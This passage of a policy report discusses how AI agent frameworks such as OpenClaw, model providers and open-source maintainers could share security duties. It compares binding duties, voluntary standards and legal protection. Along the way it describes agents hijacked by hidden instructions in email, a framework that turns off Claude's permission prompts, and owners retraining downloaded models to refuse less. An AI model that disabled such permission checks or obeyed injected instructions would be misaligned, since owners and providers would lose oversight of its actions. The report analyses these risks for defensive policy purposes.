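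Providers also make safety features that a framework can use or override. OpenClaw gives users of OpenAI's models an optional review in which a separate agent, instead of the owner, approves actions that would leave the sandbox. But if the owner has told OpenClaw to run commands without approval, it overrides the safe default in Anthropic's command-line tool for Claude and starts the tool's sessions with permission requests turned off.

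Because a rented model processes everything the agent sends it, its provider may notice attacks that no single owner could. If the same hidden instruction appears in the mail of 500 customers in one morning, the provider can warn them or block the instruction. Small misuse is much harder to recognise. Forty emails asking for money could come from a hijacked agent or from someone raising funds for a school trip, and the provider doesn't know what the owner asked for. It also can't see what a command did on the owner's computer unless the framework sends back the result. If the provider monitors more closely, it reads more private mail and sometimes cuts off an innocent customer's agent halfway through a job.

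This oversight ends when an owner switches to a downloaded model. The model's developer can train it to refuse harmful requests before release, but a skilled owner can retrain it to refuse less. In OpenClaw, switching from a rented model to a local one takes little more than changing the settings. Very strict terms could therefore drive away some of the customers a provider most wants to watch, although many would stay because running a capable model at home takes expensive hardware.

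### Legal duties on suppliers

The main argument for putting duties on suppliers is that there are few of them. If 100,000 people ran the same framework and 80 percent never changed its settings, one safer default would protect 80,000 owners, including those who have never heard of prompt injection. Inspecting every agent's settings once would take about 165,000 hours by the earlier estimate, and owners could still change them afterward.

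The main argument against such a duty is that volunteers might stop publishing. Steinberger wrote that most of OpenClaw's maintainers have day jobs, and the security plan on the project's trust site describes contributors as giving "their best effort". A badly written duty could easily overwhelm them. If the law required a considered answer to every security report, and each answer took half an hour, the 1,309 reports would have occupied one person full-time from January to the end of April. More than half of that time would have gone on invalid reports. The project behind curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, stopped paying for bug reports in January after a flood of worthless ones.

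A related objection is that people can copy open-source code and publish it from another country. This is a serious problem for a rule that removes a popular feature, because many owners would switch to a copy that still has it. It matters less for a default that owners can change, since anyone who dislikes it can edit a setting instead. Even if a tenth of the 80,000 owners switched to a less strict version, 72,000 would still be protected.

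Duties can also differ between volunteers and companies. A company like Microsoft, which has built its Autopilot product on OpenClaw, has paid staff and customers, so it can keep a security contact, deliver fixes and answer to a regulator. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, a 2024 law on the security of software and connected devices, makes a similar distinction. It sets lighter duties for organisations that support open-source projects intended for commercial use. They must have a security policy, cooperate with the authorities and, where they are involved in development, report flaws that attackers are exploiting, but the law exempts them from fines. OpenClaw's foundation is probably one of these organisations.

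### Duty, standard or legal protection

A government could impose a binding duty, encourage a voluntary standard, or protect suppliers from some lawsuits if they meet a standard.

| Approach | Why a supplier would comply | Who it misses | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding duty | Fines or orders to fix the product | Anonymous projects and those abroad | Volunteers give up |
| Voluntary standard | Reputation and customers' demands | Suppliers who don't care | Little changes for home users |
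| Legal protection | Less risk of paying compensation | Suppliers who had little risk to begin with | Victims lose claims while the standard goes out of date |

Voluntary standards are already appearing. GenSecAI's *OCSAS*, a community-written standard for OpenClaw, lists controls such as keeping the Gateway off the public internet, and gives the setting to use, the command that checks it and the evidence to keep. This format is practical for home builders, but because the standard is voluntary, it will mostly attract people who would invite a technical counselor. Insurers, banks or corporate customers could widen its use by offering better terms to people who comply.

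Legal protection may offer volunteers in Europe little reward. OpenClaw's foundation, for example, is probably already exempt from the EU's product liability rules, so it has few claims to fear. Protection would be worth more to companies, and perhaps to maintainers in the United States, where the legal position of a free framework is unclear. It should cover only flaws that the supplier didn't know about and couldn't reasonably have found, and suppliers should have to qualify again whenever the standard changes. It also shouldn't change anyone else's liability, so that the former colleague who lost 900 dollars could still claim from the agent's owner.

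Companies that supply frameworks, models or skill marketplaces as a business should probably have a short list of binding duties, including safe defaults, quick security fixes, and a warning to everyone who installed a skill that later proved malicious. A model provider's duties should cover only the services it still runs. For unpaid maintainers, a voluntary standard with public money for security work would be more realistic than fines. This arrangement would miss a popular marketplace run by a non-profit, such as ClawHub. Its mistakes can affect as many people as a company's, so it should also have a duty to warn users, with help to pay for it.
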